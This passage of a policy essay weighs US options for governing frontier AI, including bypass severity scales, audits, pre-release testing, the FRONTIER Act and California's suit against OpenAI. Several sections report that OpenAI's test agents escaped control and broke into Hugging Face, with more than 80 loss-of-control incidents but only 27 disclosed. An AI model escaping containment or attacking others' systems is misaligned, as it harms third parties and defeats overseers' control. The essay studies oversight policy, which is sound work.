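Any list also leaves out most defenders. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, while Anthropic had announced about 200 participants in Project Glasswing by June. But many hospitals run the same software, so giving a model to the company that writes it can protect thousands of them. This is a good reason to favour software makers and maintainers over large companies that mainly want to scan their own networks.

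Favouritism is harder to rule out while the messages about cleared partners stay secret. A fairer system would publish its criteria, let any organisation that met them apply, and set a deadline for an answer.

### A common scale for bypasses

Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale that would help people judge how serious a safeguard bypass is. A bypass would rank near the bottom if it got a model to explain a minor bug that other public models can also find, and near the top if pasting in one paragraph unlocked complete attacks on many kinds of system. Officials could then let a company keep its model online while it fixed a minor bypass.

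The security industry has long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 in a similar way. Its experience suggests that a score alone isn't enough to decide how to respond. Attackers ignore many flaws with high scores and exploit some with modest scores, so in 2021 CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritize flaws that attackers were already using. A bypass scale would likewise need published rules for responding, such as how many days a company has to fix a bypass at each level.

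The companies would benefit from a scale that makes bypasses of their own safeguards look minor. This conflict of interest would matter less if CAISI or AISI rated the bypasses and, once the company had fixed them, published its reasons. Anthropic's initial group also left out OpenAI, which Kahn took as a possible sign of distrust between the two companies, though Anthropic said others could join.

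In the same article, Kahn cited a Financial Times report that the government was working with leading companies on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A company that met them could reasonably expect officials not to object to a model's release. Such standards would speed up releases only for companies that know what the standards require.

### Audits instead of permits

Dean Ball wants government-supervised private auditors to check AI companies, but he objects to the cost of holding models back. In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that developers earn back much of the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies the government allows to use a model.

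An auditor can work all year, so a new model doesn't have to wait for an inspection. Auditors can also look at how a company uses and tests models internally, which a review of finished products would miss. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors can verify limits on AI development as well as on release.

Audits would face two serious problems that Khan notes: the companies would choose and pay their own auditors, and hardly anyone outside the companies is qualified for the job yet. Even the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

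Rotating the auditors, or letting someone other than the developers choose them, would reduce the conflict of interest. Khan suggests having the government do the assessments itself. Private inspectors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle, but there are only about five leading AI developers. Government inspectors could see classified evidence and wouldn't depend on the developers for income. But a company that fears political retaliation might prefer a private auditor to an official who works for the president.

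A company can also pass an audit by following a weak policy. To prevent this, Congress would have to set minimum standards or let auditors judge whether the safety measures are good enough.

### Testing without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint proposes mandatory testing of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

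Khan examined the blueprint clause by clause and concluded that it "quietly" turns a mandatory test into something closer to advice. A developer could publish a warning that its model is dangerous and sell the model anyway. The deadline weakens the test further when CAISI is busiest. If four companies submitted models at once and CAISI could finish only two tests by the deadline, the other two models would go on sale without a completed test.

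OpenAI replies that decisions about release should stay with developers, who would answer to the public and face liability for severe harm. This is an advantage for free speech, because no official could hold up a model for political reasons, and the automatic deadline prevents an endless delay. But publicity and lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe, as Khan says. She would give CAISI enough money to keep up, or replace the automatic permission with a short extension. The extension is a good compromise if the law allows only one.

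Khan also worries that Congress might cancel state laws too early. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests and certify auditors, and until then neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal ones are ready.

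A less noticed provision of the blueprint would stop federal agencies from using frontier models that haven't passed a recognised safety evaluation. The government could adopt this rule more quickly because it already controls what it buys and would need no new power over private sales. Khan warns that the rule could limit agencies to a few established companies unless small developers can get tested too.

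Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. Both proposals offer more protection against dangerous models than OpenAI's, but they would need strict deadlines and prompt court review to avoid becoming the kind of licensing that critics fear.

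### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill began as the part on frontier models in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have made CAISI permanent by law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and displaced some state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

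The bill's duties increase with a company's size. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels:

- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety policy and undergo a yearly audit.
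- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

This private assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a difficult question to delegate to a contractor. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

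The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

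These limits would have made the June order against Anthropic much harder to issue. For a hacking tool, the bill requires a material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, by providing help that isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic says other public models could write the exploit in Amazon's report, so officials would have needed evidence of something worse. The public-availability condition would also weaken the case for renewing an order once an open model with similar abilities appeared.

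Commerce would still have one important way around these protections, which is to use export controls again. According to Trahan's summary, the bill would make an emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", but Commerce could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence. To close this gap, Congress would have to limit export controls explicitly.

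The bill might also miss dangerous models because it uses the same computing threshold as SB 53, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models apparently fall below. The summary says that officials could raise the threshold by regulation but mentions no power to lower it. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and leaving startups alone.

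For the models it does cover, the bill addresses internal dangers better than a review of new releases would. It treats loss of control as a critical safety incident, apparently even if no one is hurt, unlike California's law. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in.

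He also wanted a committee vote in September. Early that month, the bill had gone no further than its referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill hasn't become law by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

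### Suing the developer

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He relied on two rules that weren't written for AI, a law against unfair business practices and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

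OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out his company for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other developers have the same problem, that may show that it is hard to solve, but it also makes an attack easier to foresee.

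The suit has already revealed information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company still refuses to provide details of all the incidents. Fifteen states have separately demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

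The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far larger if the judge counted every misled customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits would probably matter more.

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to be careful in advance, both in internal tests and in releases. The usual complaint about liability is that it comes too late, and a payment to a hospital can't undo its patients' deaths. But liability also leaves the company free to publish until someone proves wrongdoing. California's case is especially easy to reconcile with free speech, because it concerns what OpenAI's own agents did to other people's computers.

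A case about a customer's attack would be harder. The customer chose to commit the crime, the victim may have neglected to install a patch, and another model might have worked as well. If judges made developers pay for every such attack, they might refuse legitimate security questions. A duty to take only reasonable care would reduce this risk. OpenAI's blueprint accepts accountability for severe harm and rejects blanket immunity, but Khan points out that it doesn't specify what care a developer owes, who can sue, or how much protection a company gets by following the rules.

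The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, so suits like California's could probably continue even if Congress displaced SB 53.

### Prosecuting the attacker

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 gives priority to prosecuting AI-enabled break-ins and cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. A president can't create a crime by executive order, so the section changes only how prosecutors spend their time.

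The order mentions people who employ AI agents to steal data. That description fits a criminal who uses an agent to steal a hospital's records, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because the main computer-intrusion offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack. Civil suits can cover careless testing that criminal law does not.

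Indicting hackers abroad who can't be arrested can still restrict their travel and expose their methods, but it won't fix the software they broke into or stop them from downloading the next open model.
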